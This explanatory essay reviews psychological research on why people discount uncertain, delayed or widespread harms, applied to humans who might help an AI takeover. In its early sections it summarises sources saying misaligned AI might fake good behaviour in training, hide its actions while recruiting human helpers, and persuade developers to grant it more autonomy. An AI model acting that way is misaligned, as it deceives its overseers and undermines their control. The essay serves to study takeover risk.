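# Discounting harms that are uncertain, delayed or spread across humanity

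## Expected harm, moral disengagement and helping an AI takeover

People discount a harm when they give it less weight because it is uncertain, lies in the future, or is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that may cause a handful of cancers, decades from now, in a city of a million. The owner will probably worry less about those cancers than about one worker's crushed hand. Psychologists have studied such reactions mostly with donations, small sums of money, lies told in the laboratory and judgments about imaginary disasters. Economists and philosophers have argued over when these reactions make sense. The term "discounting" doesn't imply an error, because giving a harm less weight is sometimes plainly reasonable. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death is less bad than a certain death.

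Losing control of the world to artificial intelligence is one harm that would be uncertain, delayed and spread across humanity. Some people might knowingly contribute to that loss or make it more likely. Whether they could do so while regarding their own part as negligible depends on several easily confused psychological mechanisms and on some arithmetic.

### Why an AI takeover might need people

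In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and people cannot take it back. The usual account starts with misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such systems may prefer a world in which they are fully in control, and the cleverer ones could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards to gain power later. Researchers have no widely agreed way to prevent this, and the same paper reports that leading experts consider the risk substantial.

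To take over, an AI might well need people to act for it in the physical world. Writing in Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, listed four things an AI would need to do to wipe out humankind. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of physical systems such as the means of launching nuclear weapons, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people once society had begun to collapse. The RAND team concluded that an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. Extinction is harder to bring about than takeover, so the list applies only partly here, but human help and concealment seem at least as useful to an AI that seeks control and intends to leave people alive.

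It is less clear who would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that people might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, because they believe less human control would be good, or because they are emotionally attached to AI systems. It stresses how uncertain it is whether many people have these motives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that an AI system might persuade its developers to give it more autonomy and resources.

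A helper is a person who contributes to an AI takeover, or to the risk of one, while knowing that the risk exists, even if they don't want a takeover. For example, an engineer who removes a safeguard to meet a deadline, knowing that it is there to stop a system from seizing control, is a helper even if a takeover would horrify them. Someone whom an AI system tricks into running malicious code, with no idea what the code is for, is a victim rather than a helper.

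### Expected harm

In most cases the engineer does no harm, because the safeguard turns out not to have mattered. The standard way to measure an act like this is by its expected harm, which is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up over all the outcomes.

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

The added risk of a person's act is the amount by which it raises the probability of a harm. If a takeover had a 10 percent chance of happening anyway, and the act raises that to 10.00001 percent, the added risk is one in ten million. The helper is responsible for that increase, not for the whole 10 percent.

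Now suppose that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive. The act adds

1/10,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 expected deaths.

If we assume that a takeover has an even chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, the figure halves to 400. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely. It treats the difference between 25 percent and 90 percent of humanity dying, in expectation, as too small to change what most people should do. With those percentages, the helper's act adds 200 or 720 expected deaths. The amount by which the act raises the risk of a takeover matters far more. A helper who adds a risk of one in a hundred thousand does a hundred times the expected harm of one who adds a risk of one in ten million, but nobody can measure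 such risks precisely enough to tell the two helpers apart.

With 8 billion lives at stake, even an added risk of one in 8 billion amounts to one expected death. That total counts only deaths, so it leaves out what survivors would lose by living under AI systems they did not choose and cannot remove, as well as everyone who would have been born later.

The figure of 800 is an expected number of deaths, and no list of 800 victims exists, even in principle. The act has a one in ten million chance of killing everybody, and otherwise it changes nothing. It therefore raises each living person's chance of dying by one in ten million, which is too little for anyone to notice.

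Expected harm shrinks in exact proportion to a harm's probability, but it doesn't depend on delay or spread. A death in thirty years counts as much as a death tomorrow unless someone adds a term for time, and 800 certain deaths in one village count the same as a one-in-ten-million risk of death for each of 8 billion people. Someone who gives an uncertain harm proportionately less weight is therefore applying the formula correctly. The cases that need explaining are those in which people discount a harm by more than its probability warrants, or discount it because it is delayed or spread out. Some philosophers reject expected harm as a guide at very small probabilities, and others think that delay should count for something. Those disputes need a longer discussion, so the formula serves as a baseline for now.

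### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

Someone helping an AI takeover might calculate the expected harm correctly but find a way not to mind it. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how people with ordinary moral standards can do serious harm and still think well of themselves. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) describes how people compare their conduct with their standards and hold back from breaking them because they foresee that they would condemn themselves afterwards. This restraint works only when something activates it, so two people with identical standards can behave quite differently if one of them has found a way to keep it inactive.

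Moral disengagement is Bandura's name for the ways people avoid censuring themselves when they violate their own moral standards. He sorted eight of these by whether they change how a person sees the conduct, their responsibility for it, its outcome or its victim.

People can redescribe their harmful conduct by giving it a worthy purpose or a harmless name, or by comparing it with something worse. Someone helping an AI take over could call the surrender of human control "progress", or point out how badly humans have run things so far. Bandura thought these the most powerful methods of moral disengagement, because a person who comes to see a harmful act as noble does more than tolerate it and may even take pride in it.

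In disengagement of agency, people still see the act as bad but shift responsibility for it to an authority or spread it across a group. Bandura describes a prison guard who took part in 126 executions. His job was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair, and he said, "I never pulled the trigger". Dividing a large task into small ones has the same effect in an office, where people attend to the details of their own jobs and lose sight of the whole task's purpose.

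In moral disengagement focused on the victim, people who cause harm see those who suffer as less than human or blame them for what happens to them.

That leaves the outcome, where Bandura placed what later writers usually call minimizing consequences. He described how people first avoid facing the harm they cause or play it down, and if that fails they attack the evidence for it, as the tobacco industry did for years over lung cancer. As long as one of these works, they see nothing to condemn themselves for. Bandura's fullest example is Frank Terpil, an American who was disgraced at the Central Intelligence Agency and went on to supply dictators with weapons and torture equipment. Terpil deliberately avoided finding out how his customers would use the goods, explaining that "you have to blank it off".

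Of the eight mechanisms, this one is closest to discounting, though it is easy to overstate the similarity. Bandura wrote that people find it easier to harm others when they cannot see the suffering and when the act is far from its effects in space or time. He cited Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, and obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident. He also cited a 1970 study by Tilker, in which even a strong sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm. These experiments varied how well participants could perceive the immediate pain of one person nearby. They did not test how people respond to harm that is improbable, decades away or spread across billions of people. People may well disregard unseen victims and improbable ones for similar reasons, but showing this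 would take separate evidence. Terpil's case is even weaker evidence of a cause, since it rests on what a fugitive chose to tell interviewers.

In discussing comparison, Bandura warned that weighing long-term costs against benefits is unreliable, because the future is uncertain, human judgment is biased, and estimates of how grave a threat is are largely subjective. Calculations of expected harm have the same weakness. A helper who would rather not face the 800 deaths can decide that the true added risk is one in a hundred billion, which comes to less than a tenth of one death, and nobody can measure the risk to show otherwise.

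### What critics say against it

Researchers in business ethics have complained that "moral disengagement" is used for both a process and a trait. Bandura meant a process, a way of reasoning about a particular act while keeping to the same standards in the rest of life. Many later studies measured a trait, a lasting tendency to disengage that is stronger in some people than others, and several of them drew conclusions about the process from a questionnaire about the trait. The difference matters because a conscientious engineer might disengage under the wrong circumstances if disengagement is a process, whereas if it is a trait, the concern is a minority of people who make excuses easily, and an employer might hope to screen them out. Bandura objected to the trait reading in later years, though in his 2002 paper he described "high moral disengagers", who feel little guilt and are quick to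 resort to aggression.

A second, more basic criticism comes from developmental psychology. People often break one moral principle because they think another matters more, as when they lie to save a life. They may do so after much thought and with regret. A researcher can call them disengaged only after deciding that they were wrong. In one questionnaire, Bandura and his colleagues counted agreement with the statement that it is all right to fight to protect your friends as a sign of disengagement, though many people would sincerely agree with it. The critics add that public statements by people under attack, such as tobacco executives, are poor evidence of a clear conscience, because people in that position are unlikely to voice doubts.

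Bandura partly answered this by reporting that adolescents who differ widely in delinquency do not differ in their abstract moral values. Values alone therefore cannot explain who does harm, but the finding does not show that whatever else explains it is an excuse rather than a different reading of the situation.

Suppose that someone helps an AI system by giving it wide access to a company's computers, and says that the chance of a takeover is too small to worry about. This person may be minimizing consequences in Bandura's sense, playing down the harm to avoid feeling guilty. They may just as well believe what they say, since reasonable people read the evidence differently, and if they are wrong, they have made an honest mistake about the facts. Their words would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, one would have to show that motive affects the estimate, for instance that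 people put the risk lower when they stand to gain from ignoring it.

### Jones's six features of moral intensity

Bandura's mechanisms need a motive, which people have when they have done something that troubles their conscience or are about to. But people who have done nothing and have nothing to gain can also feel little concern about a harm. In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that people feel a stronger moral obligation about some issues than others because of features of the issues themselves. He called the strength of this obligation moral intensity, and he deliberately excluded the decision-maker's own values, knowledge and moral development from it. He expected higher intensity to make people more likely to notice that an issue is a moral one, judge it as such, intend to act well, and follow through. He took these four stages from an earlier model by the psychologist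 James Rest.

Jones named six features. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, an article on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, reproduces his definitions. Researchers tested the features in many studies over three decades, but the results remained somewhat inconsistent. In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) reviewed 125 empirical papers and classified the effect each paper found for each feature at each of Rest's stages. The table paraphrases Jones's definitions and lists Kusyk and Schwartz's conclusions beside them.

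| Feature | An issue is more intense when … | Association with ethical decisions, according to Kusyk and Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | the total harm to all victims is larger | consistent |
| Social consensus | more people agree that the act is wrong | consistent |
| Probability of effect | the act is likelier to happen and likelier to cause the predicted harm | moderate |
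| Temporal immediacy | the harm begins sooner | moderate |
| Concentration of effect | a harm of a given size falls on fewer people | moderate |
| Proximity | the decision-maker feels closer to the victims | weak |

A helper's contribution scores about as low as possible on the three features that matter for discounting, which are probability of effect, temporal immediacy and concentration of effect. It has a one in ten million chance of causing the harm, the harm may be years away, and it falls on everyone alive. But the contribution scores as high as possible on magnitude, one of the two best-supported features. Jones's model therefore doesn't clearly predict how a helper would feel, because it doesn't specify how to weigh an enormous magnitude against a minute probability. Concentration is the feature that differs most clearly from expected harm. By Jones's definition, taking a dollar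 from each of ten thousand people is less intense than taking ten thousand dollars from one person, although the sum is the same. Jones was describing how people react to issues, and his description could be right even if people shouldn't react that way.

The review's "moderate" result is modest, and it is weaker still because sorting papers by what they found shows how regularly an association appears but much less about how large it is. The features are also hard to separate. *The Effect of Moral Intensity on Ethical Judgment* treats magnitude, probability and immediacy as a single factor, the "probable magnitude of consequences", because people's answers to questions about the three were correlated. That combined factor affected judgments when the researchers compared different people. When they compared the same person's answers across cases, changes to the scenario still had an effect,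 but the person's own rating of its intensity did not. If people combine size, likelihood and delay in this way, a survey can't show which of them affects their judgments. Concentration was even harder to measure. The researchers had to discard both of their questions about it because they failed to capture what Jones meant by the term.

Moores, Smith and Limayem (2018), in *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, object to testing the features one at a time because Jones proposed a single construct with six parts. This is a fair objection as far as Jones's construct is concerned, since a middling score for one part does not refute the whole. It is less help to anyone judging whether uncertainty, delay and spread are each a good reason for caring less, because that requires knowing about them separately.

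Studies of AI have so far mostly avoided this problem. *The context of AI transformation*, which applies Jones's model to workplace judgments of AI tools, tests magnitude and proximity but not probability of effect, because the probability of harm from such tools is itself uncertain. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it means that probability, the feature on which a helper's case most depends, is also the one experimenters find hardest to build into a scenario about AI.

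### Three questions to keep apart

Bandura and Jones both give reasons to expect people to care less about a harm like the 800 expected deaths. A hurried reader could conclude more from their work than it establishes, because the topic involves three different questions.

An experiment that changes only the probability, the delay or the number of victims can settle whether people discount a given kind of harm.

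Experiments can't settle whether people are wrong to discount such harms, because that is a question about what they ought to do. Answering it requires a standard, and expected harm is the most obvious one, though not the only one. By that standard, a one-in-ten-million risk of killing everyone should get the same weight as 800 certain deaths, so people are right to discount it to that level but wrong to ignore it.

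Whether discounting leads people to do harm is also a question of fact, but evidence that people discount harms does not answer it. A person may discount a harm heavily and never be in a position to cause it, or may start discounting it too late to affect what they do. For example, an engineer who removed a safeguard may tell a colleague who asks about it that the risk was negligible. The engineer may always have thought so. The thought may instead have come as the deadline approached, and without it the engineer would have kept the safeguard. Or it may have come only when the colleague asked, in which case it explains how the engineer feels about the decision but not why the safeguard was removed.

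## How concern changes with the number of victims

Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of victims. People's concern does not rise as much, and psychologists disagree about the size of the gap. The gap matters for anyone who helps an AI takeover, because a takeover could harm everyone alive.

### Three possible curves

Imagine plotting how much concern a person feels, V, against the number of people harmed, n.

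If concern is proportional, V = n, and the hundredth victim adds as much as the first.

If concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, it can be modeled as V = nᵃ, where V is the weight given to n deaths and a lies between 0 and 1. Each death adds weight, but less than the one before. With a = 0.5, a hundred deaths weigh ten times as much as one death, and a million deaths weigh a thousand times as much as one.

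If concern falls as the number of victims grows, a person may care less about a hundred deaths than about one.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, suspects that people's actual feelings follow the flattening curve at best and sometimes the falling one. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), he calls the falling curve the collapse of compassion and offers it as part of the reason people have repeatedly ignored genocide. He thinks the proportional curve is a defensible guide to how people ought to value lives, and so is an even steeper one, since very large losses can destroy a community as well as its members.

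The flattening curve comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that the stronger a stimulus is, the more it has to increase before people notice a change. S. S. Stevens later showed that power functions like nᵃ describe many sensations well. In some studies of brightness a is 0.5, so people judge a light four times as intense to be twice as bright.

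*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) proposed that people value lives in much the same way. It cites an experiment by Summers and colleagues on how people perceive the death tolls of wars, in which the exponent a was 0.32. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) But when the experimenters presented the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, a rose to 0.99, almost exactly proportional. Because the exponent changes so much with the wording, it can't be a fixed feature of how people perceive death.

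The shape of the curve greatly affects how much a helper cares about adding a one-in-ten-million risk of killing everyone. If concern is proportional to the number of deaths, that risk weighs as much as 800 deaths. If concern follows the curve for wars, eight billion deaths feel about 1,500 times as bad as one death, so a one-in-ten-million chance of them feels about one seven-thousandth as bad as one death. On the same curve, the risk feels 8.5 times as bad as one death if the helper thinks of it as 800 expected deaths. These numbers are only an illustration, because they extend the curve far beyond the death toll of any actual war. Still, a helper who multiplies the harm by the correct probability could conclude that almost nothing is at stake, because they have badly underestimated the harm.

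### Psychic numbing

In 1967 the American psychiatrist Robert Lifton published a study of survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. They said that they very quickly "ceased to feel". Lifton called this psychic numbing, and it allowed rescue workers to keep working.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues adopted only part of Lifton's idea. They used the term "psychophysical numbing" for a failure to perceive differences between large numbers. This failure doesn't require a shock or protect anyone. Slovic later returned to Lifton's phrase but applied it to people who learn about mass killing from far away and do nothing. Survivors of a bombing have strong feelings to shut off, whereas someone reading a death toll may never have had any. Lifton's work is therefore poor evidence about how people react to statistics. Some researchers suspect that people also suppress their feelings about large groups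 to avoid distress, but an experiment that finds little feeling can't by itself show whether people suppressed it.

### Paying for birds, wilderness and clean water

The best-known evidence that the number of victims barely affects concern comes from a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

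*Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, lists this result with several others. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. In a study of drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorination about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, but the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

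Scope insensitivity is the name for valuations like these, which change little when the size of the harm changes greatly. If concern really followed a power function, each result would give a value for a:

a = log(ratio of responses) ÷ log(ratio of sizes)

| What people valued or judged | Increase in size | Increase in response | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
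| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Risk from drinking water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |
| Death tolls of wars | 9 times | 2 times | 0.32 |

These exponents differ so much that a single law of perception is unlikely to explain them all. The essay describes two other explanations. People may picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect. Or they may pay just enough to feel that they have done their duty. Both explanations predict an almost flat line, which is closer to the result for birds than any ordinary psychophysical curve.

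The people who gave these answers may not have been mistaken. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, however much they think the swans are worth. For a huge problem, this reader would contribute a fair share, perhaps $50, and count on others to do the same. Budgets do limit what people can give, but $80 is well below what many households could find for something they cared about. A fair share should also be larger for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, unless saving the larger number costs no more.

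People may also doubt that a large scheme will work. But to justify offering $88 for 200,000 birds and $80 for 2,000, they would have to think the large scheme about ninety times less likely to succeed. Such doubts, limited budgets and ideas about a fair share could together largely explain why offers rise so little with the number of birds, and a survey that asks only for a dollar figure can't rule that out. These explanations are less convincing for answers that cost the respondent nothing, such as how long a fraudster should spend in prison.

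A limited budget is also a weaker excuse for causing harm than for failing to help. A donor who has given all they can afford has a reason to stop. But an engineer who leaves a safeguard in place misses one deadline, whether the safeguard protects eight people or 8 billion.

### Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 or 250,000

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' own experiments avoided the problem of personal budgets by asking people to spend someone else's money. In one, 54 students imagined being an official of a small developing country who was considering several programmes for funding. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. At first, the students compared each water programme only with a transport programme and a jobs programme at home. On a scale from −6 to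 +6, where positive numbers favour the refugees, the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. When the researchers later asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44 percent chose the small camp and 14 percent the large one.

In another experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a camp a plane with water-purification equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. In a small camp, the plane might raise the share of sick people who had enough clean water from 5 to 50 percent. In a large camp, it would raise that share only from 5 to 7 percent. Students chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent when it was large.

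The researchers also asked 165 students how many lives a new medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 percent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

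The camp experiments kept the number of people saved constant and varied the number left in danger, so they bear only indirectly on the flattening curve. Bartels (2006) attributes such results largely to people's sensitivity to the proportion of a threatened group that a programme saves. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues that this sensitivity is an error, because the existence of people who can't be helped is no reason to do less for those who can. Some evidence suggests that people who make the error haven't thought hard about it. According to *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, people who would rather save 10 out of 10 lives than 11 out of 100 tend to do worse on tests of reflection and numeracy. Preferring the higher proportion was not linked to worse scores when it didn't mean saving fewer lives.

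The refugee-camp result failed to replicate. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the camp and plane experiments in five rounds with 4,799 participants in the United States and Britain. Both replications of the plane experiment succeeded, but all three replications of the camp experiment found the opposite of the original result, with participants preferring to save 4,500 people in the larger camp. The researchers measured the effect by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that camp size explains, leaving aside the experiment's other factors. For the camp experiment, it was 0.14 in the original and 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in the reversed replications. For the plane experiment, it was 0.55 in the original and 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications.

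Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including how participants compared the programmes, their ideology and knowledge, and a wish to put their own country first. The plane experiment also stated the percentages, making it clear that 50 percent is a lot and 7 percent is a little, whereas the camp experiment gave only the number of refugees. Participants may therefore have seen a camp of 250,000 as the worse emergency. If so, people favour high percentages mainly when they see the percentages. An experiment on airport safety that Slovic describes is consistent with this. Students gave more support to a measure that would save 98 percent of 150 lives than students in another group gave to one that would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 percent of 150 lives drew more support than saving all 150.

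This sensitivity to proportions could make a helper either more or less concerned. A takeover that kills everyone has the highest possible proportion of victims, which should make it feel worse. But a helper whose act slightly raises the chance of a takeover adds a small amount to a large existing danger, much as water for 4,500 of 250,000 refugees removes a small amount from one. That addition can seem negligible compared with the whole danger, though the act does as much expected harm as it would if the risk had started at zero.

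### One named child or millions of strangers

Researchers who claim that concern falls as the number of victims grows need to show that people care less about many victims than about one. For evidence, Slovic relied on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help one specific person more than anonymous or numerous victims.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports an experiment in which people who had just taken part in another study could give up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, such as an estimate that 3 million Zambians were going hungry, and others read both. Rokia's story alone raised far more than the statistics alone. Adding the statistics to her story cut the average gift to $1.43, which was not reliably different from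 the $1.14 average for the statistics alone.

This comparison changes two things at once, since Rokia is both a single victim and a vivid one. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov came closer to isolating the effect of the number of victims. They asked people in Israel to contribute to an expensive treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same sum needed in both cases. People gave more for the single child than for the group. Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic then found that Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy called Moussa together than to either child alone.

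Slovic inferred from a handful of comparisons, involving one, two, eight and several million people, that compassion might begin to decline with the second victim. That is little evidence for such a general pattern. The pattern also has to be consistent with events such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, after which private donors gave more than $1 billion. Slovic mentions the tsunami himself and attributes the response to vivid news coverage.

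The falling curve has since lost most of its support. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) replicated and extended the work on Rokia and found no effect (partial eta squared = .000, with a confidence interval reaching only .003). A meta-analysis of 41 earlier comparisons had already put the average effect at r = .05, which explains a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. When Maier and colleagues re-examined those comparisons and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to r = .002.

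The experiment with eight sick children also failed to replicate. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,000 Americans to imagine that they had just earned $5 and to say how much of it they would donate. Donations averaged around $3 throughout, with no detectable difference between reading about one child or eight, or between seeing names and photographs or not. The design had weaknesses, because the money was imaginary and many participants offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden some differences. But the original study had only 112 participants, and the new one was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than Kogut and Ritov had reported.

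These failures don't show that people care about victims in proportion to their number. If eight children attract the same $3 as one child, that is about 38 cents per child. Majumder and colleagues note that this is odd, since a larger problem should call for more resources. Maier and colleagues also suggest that the pattern is scope insensitivity rather than a special regard for identifiable victims. Concern that barely rises with the number affected is therefore consistent with both the replications and the older surveys about birds and wilderness, and there is now little reason to think that concern usually falls as victims are added.

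### Judging one case or comparing two

Almost all the flat results come from separate evaluation, in which each person judges one case alone. Joint evaluation, in which people judge two or more cases side by side, often produces different results. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, 69 percent chose the seven. The students who had required treatments for more common diseases to save more lives also changed their approach once they could compare the treatments. The treatments would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives, and the one that saved the most lives saved the smallest share of its patients. More than 60 percent ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16 percent by the proportion of patients saved.

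It seems that most people believe more lives matter more, but need a comparison to apply that belief. A figure such as 4,500 lives saved is hard to react to by itself, because few people know whether it is a lot for a given kind of programme, but it is obviously better than 450.

Outside experiments, people seldom see harms of different sizes side by side. The engineer is considering only one safeguard and can't compare it with another that protects a thousandth as many people. They could make a comparison by asking what they would do if removing the safeguard were certain to kill 800 people in a nearby town, but nothing in the situation prompts them to ask.

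Teaching people about the bias may lead them to distrust their sympathy for one victim without extending it to everyone else. Small and colleagues taught some participants that people tend to give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. Those participants gave less to the identifiable victim and no more to statistical victims. The underlying effect has failed to replicate, so this finding also needs repeating.

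### Whether more victims bring more blame

Research on blame is closer to the situation of someone helping an AI take over than research on donors is, because the helper contributes to a harm rather than deciding how much to help. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* describes three studies by Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, published in 2011, in which crimes with more victims seemed less serious to participants. Participants who read that a financial adviser had defrauded two or three clients recommended a longer prison sentence than those who read that he had defrauded dozens.

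In the second study, participants judged a food company whose tainted food had made people ill. They judged it more harshly if they saw a photograph of one victim with her name and occupation. When they imagined working for the company, they were less inclined to report it if there were more victims. Few experiments come as close to testing whether people will tolerate their own part in a widespread harm, though it is much easier to imagine reporting an employer than to do it.

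The third study covered 133 American court cases from 2000 to 2009 about negligent exposure to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Total damages decreased as the number of people affected increased. Unlike the experiments, these cases could differ in many other ways. Perhaps lawsuits with many plaintiffs tend to involve milder exposure. Nordgren and McDonnell explain all three results by saying that people picture a few victims more vividly than they picture a crowd. Large replications have found little sign that vivid single victims attract more help, so Nordgren and McDonnell's results need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them.

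Tan, Anderson and Basu (2025), in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, report a less dramatic pattern across four experiments with 1,617 participants. Blame rose with the size of a wrong, but less than praise rose with the size of a good deed. In one experiment, some participants compared two people who had spent 200 and 100 hours vandalizing walls with graffiti, and others compared two people who had spent the same amounts of time cleaning graffiti off. On a scale from 1 (equally blameworthy or praiseworthy) to 7 (much more so), the 200-hour vandal scored 2.77 and the 200-hour cleaner 3.71. The gap was wider for money. Stealing $350 instead of $250 from a company scored only 1.88 for extra blame, while giving $350 instead of $250 to charity scored 2.94 for extra praise.

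Tan and colleagues think that wrongdoing provokes more emotion, and that emotion makes people less sensitive to differences in size. Participants who judged vandals did describe their thinking as more emotional than those who judged cleaners did, but both groups rated it as fairly unemotional, averaging 2.38 and 1.87 on a scale where 7 was the most emotional answer. Participants who reported more emotion also tended to see a smaller difference, though this is only a correlation. In the last experiment, which concerned animal testing, the asymmetry appeared mainly among people who cared about animal welfare, as the theory predicts, but the statistical evidence that they differed from other participants was marginal.

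People may also resist saying that one wrong is less bad than another because they don't want to sound as if they are excusing it. Geiser, Silver and Small tested this idea in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, with four experiments and 2,931 participants. In one, participants chose punishments on a ten-point scale for two well-known cases of sexual misconduct. When they judged the lesser case first, they punished the graver one 2.9 points more. When they judged the graver case first, the gap shrank to 2.1 points, and the share who gave both the same punishment rose from 6 to 17 percent. In another experiment, people were more likely to call for equal punishment when asked which of two offenders deserved less than when asked which deserved more. Someone can therefore choose similar punishments for a drunk driver who kills three people and one who kills one person, even while knowing that three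 deaths are worse.

Blame that is insensitive to the size of a wrong is unlikely to encourage someone to help with a takeover. Someone who feels that any theft makes a person a thief should also feel that any contribution to a takeover is a serious wrong, however small the added risk. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, one wrong was never more than twice as large as the other, and participants were judging other people. The results are therefore too limited to show that people treat their own contribution to 8 billion deaths much like a contribution to one death.

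### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

At the far end of the scale, the number of victims can't grow any further, because everyone is dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how that outcome compares with one in which nearly everyone dies. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his question to members of the public. Participants considered three outcomes:

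- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills 100 percent

Most people ranked no catastrophe (A) best, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity (B) second, and one that kills everyone (C) worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Anyone who chooses the difference between B and C thinks extinction is uniquely bad, since the last 20 percent of deaths matter more to them than the first 80 percent.

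Only 23 percent of a British sample and 19 percent of an American sample judged extinction uniquely bad. The researchers then varied the question. In one version the catastrophe befell zebras instead of humans, and in another it left people sterile without killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

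| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The low figures in the top row are not evidence of more scope insensitivity. With 8 billion people alive, moving from A to B kills 6.4 billion and moving from B to C kills another 1.6 billion. Someone whose concern was proportional to the number of deaths would judge the difference between A and B to be four times as great as the difference between B and C. Someone whose concern followed the curve for wars, with a = 0.32, would judge it to be more than thirteen times as great. Both would give the majority's answer, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between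 them.

A person who finds extinction uniquely bad has to count something besides the deaths, such as the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Moral philosophers disagree about whether that loss should count, and for how much, and surveys can't settle the question. But the surveys suggest that many people leave the loss out because it doesn't occur to them. Reading a few sentences about the long term doubled the percentage of participants in both countries who found extinction uniquely bad. Even after reading them, half of the British participants and most of the Americans didn't find it uniquely bad, and some of those people may have considered the future and decided that present lives matter more.

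In a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78 percent of people called human extinction bad, and on average people felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. They also rated reducing the risk as somewhat more important than other areas of government such as health care and education. An engineer with the same views would take the possibility of extinction seriously, but would probably picture it as a very large number of deaths and overlook the lost future unless someone mentioned it.

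People devoted to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a comparably drastic loss of humanity's potential, judged extinction uniquely bad without a reminder. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for taking up such work. Their sample was small, with 28 people answering the basic version, and they recruited it through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and online groups concerned with existential risk. The participants had probably met Parfit's argument before, so their answers can't show whether they held this view before joining the cause or learned it there.

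## How people judge small chances of catastrophe

In the surveys about extinction, people compared catastrophes that were certain to happen. Someone who helps an AI takeover only makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, so their concern also depends on how they treat a small probability. People tend either to give a small chance more weight than it deserves or to round it down to zero. A helper who overweights a one-in-ten-million risk would worry more than its 800 expected deaths warrant, and one who rounds it to zero wouldn't worry at all.

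People can go wrong when they estimate how likely a harm is, or when they decide how much that likelihood should count. Most experimenters skip the first step by telling participants the probability, which nobody can do for a takeover.

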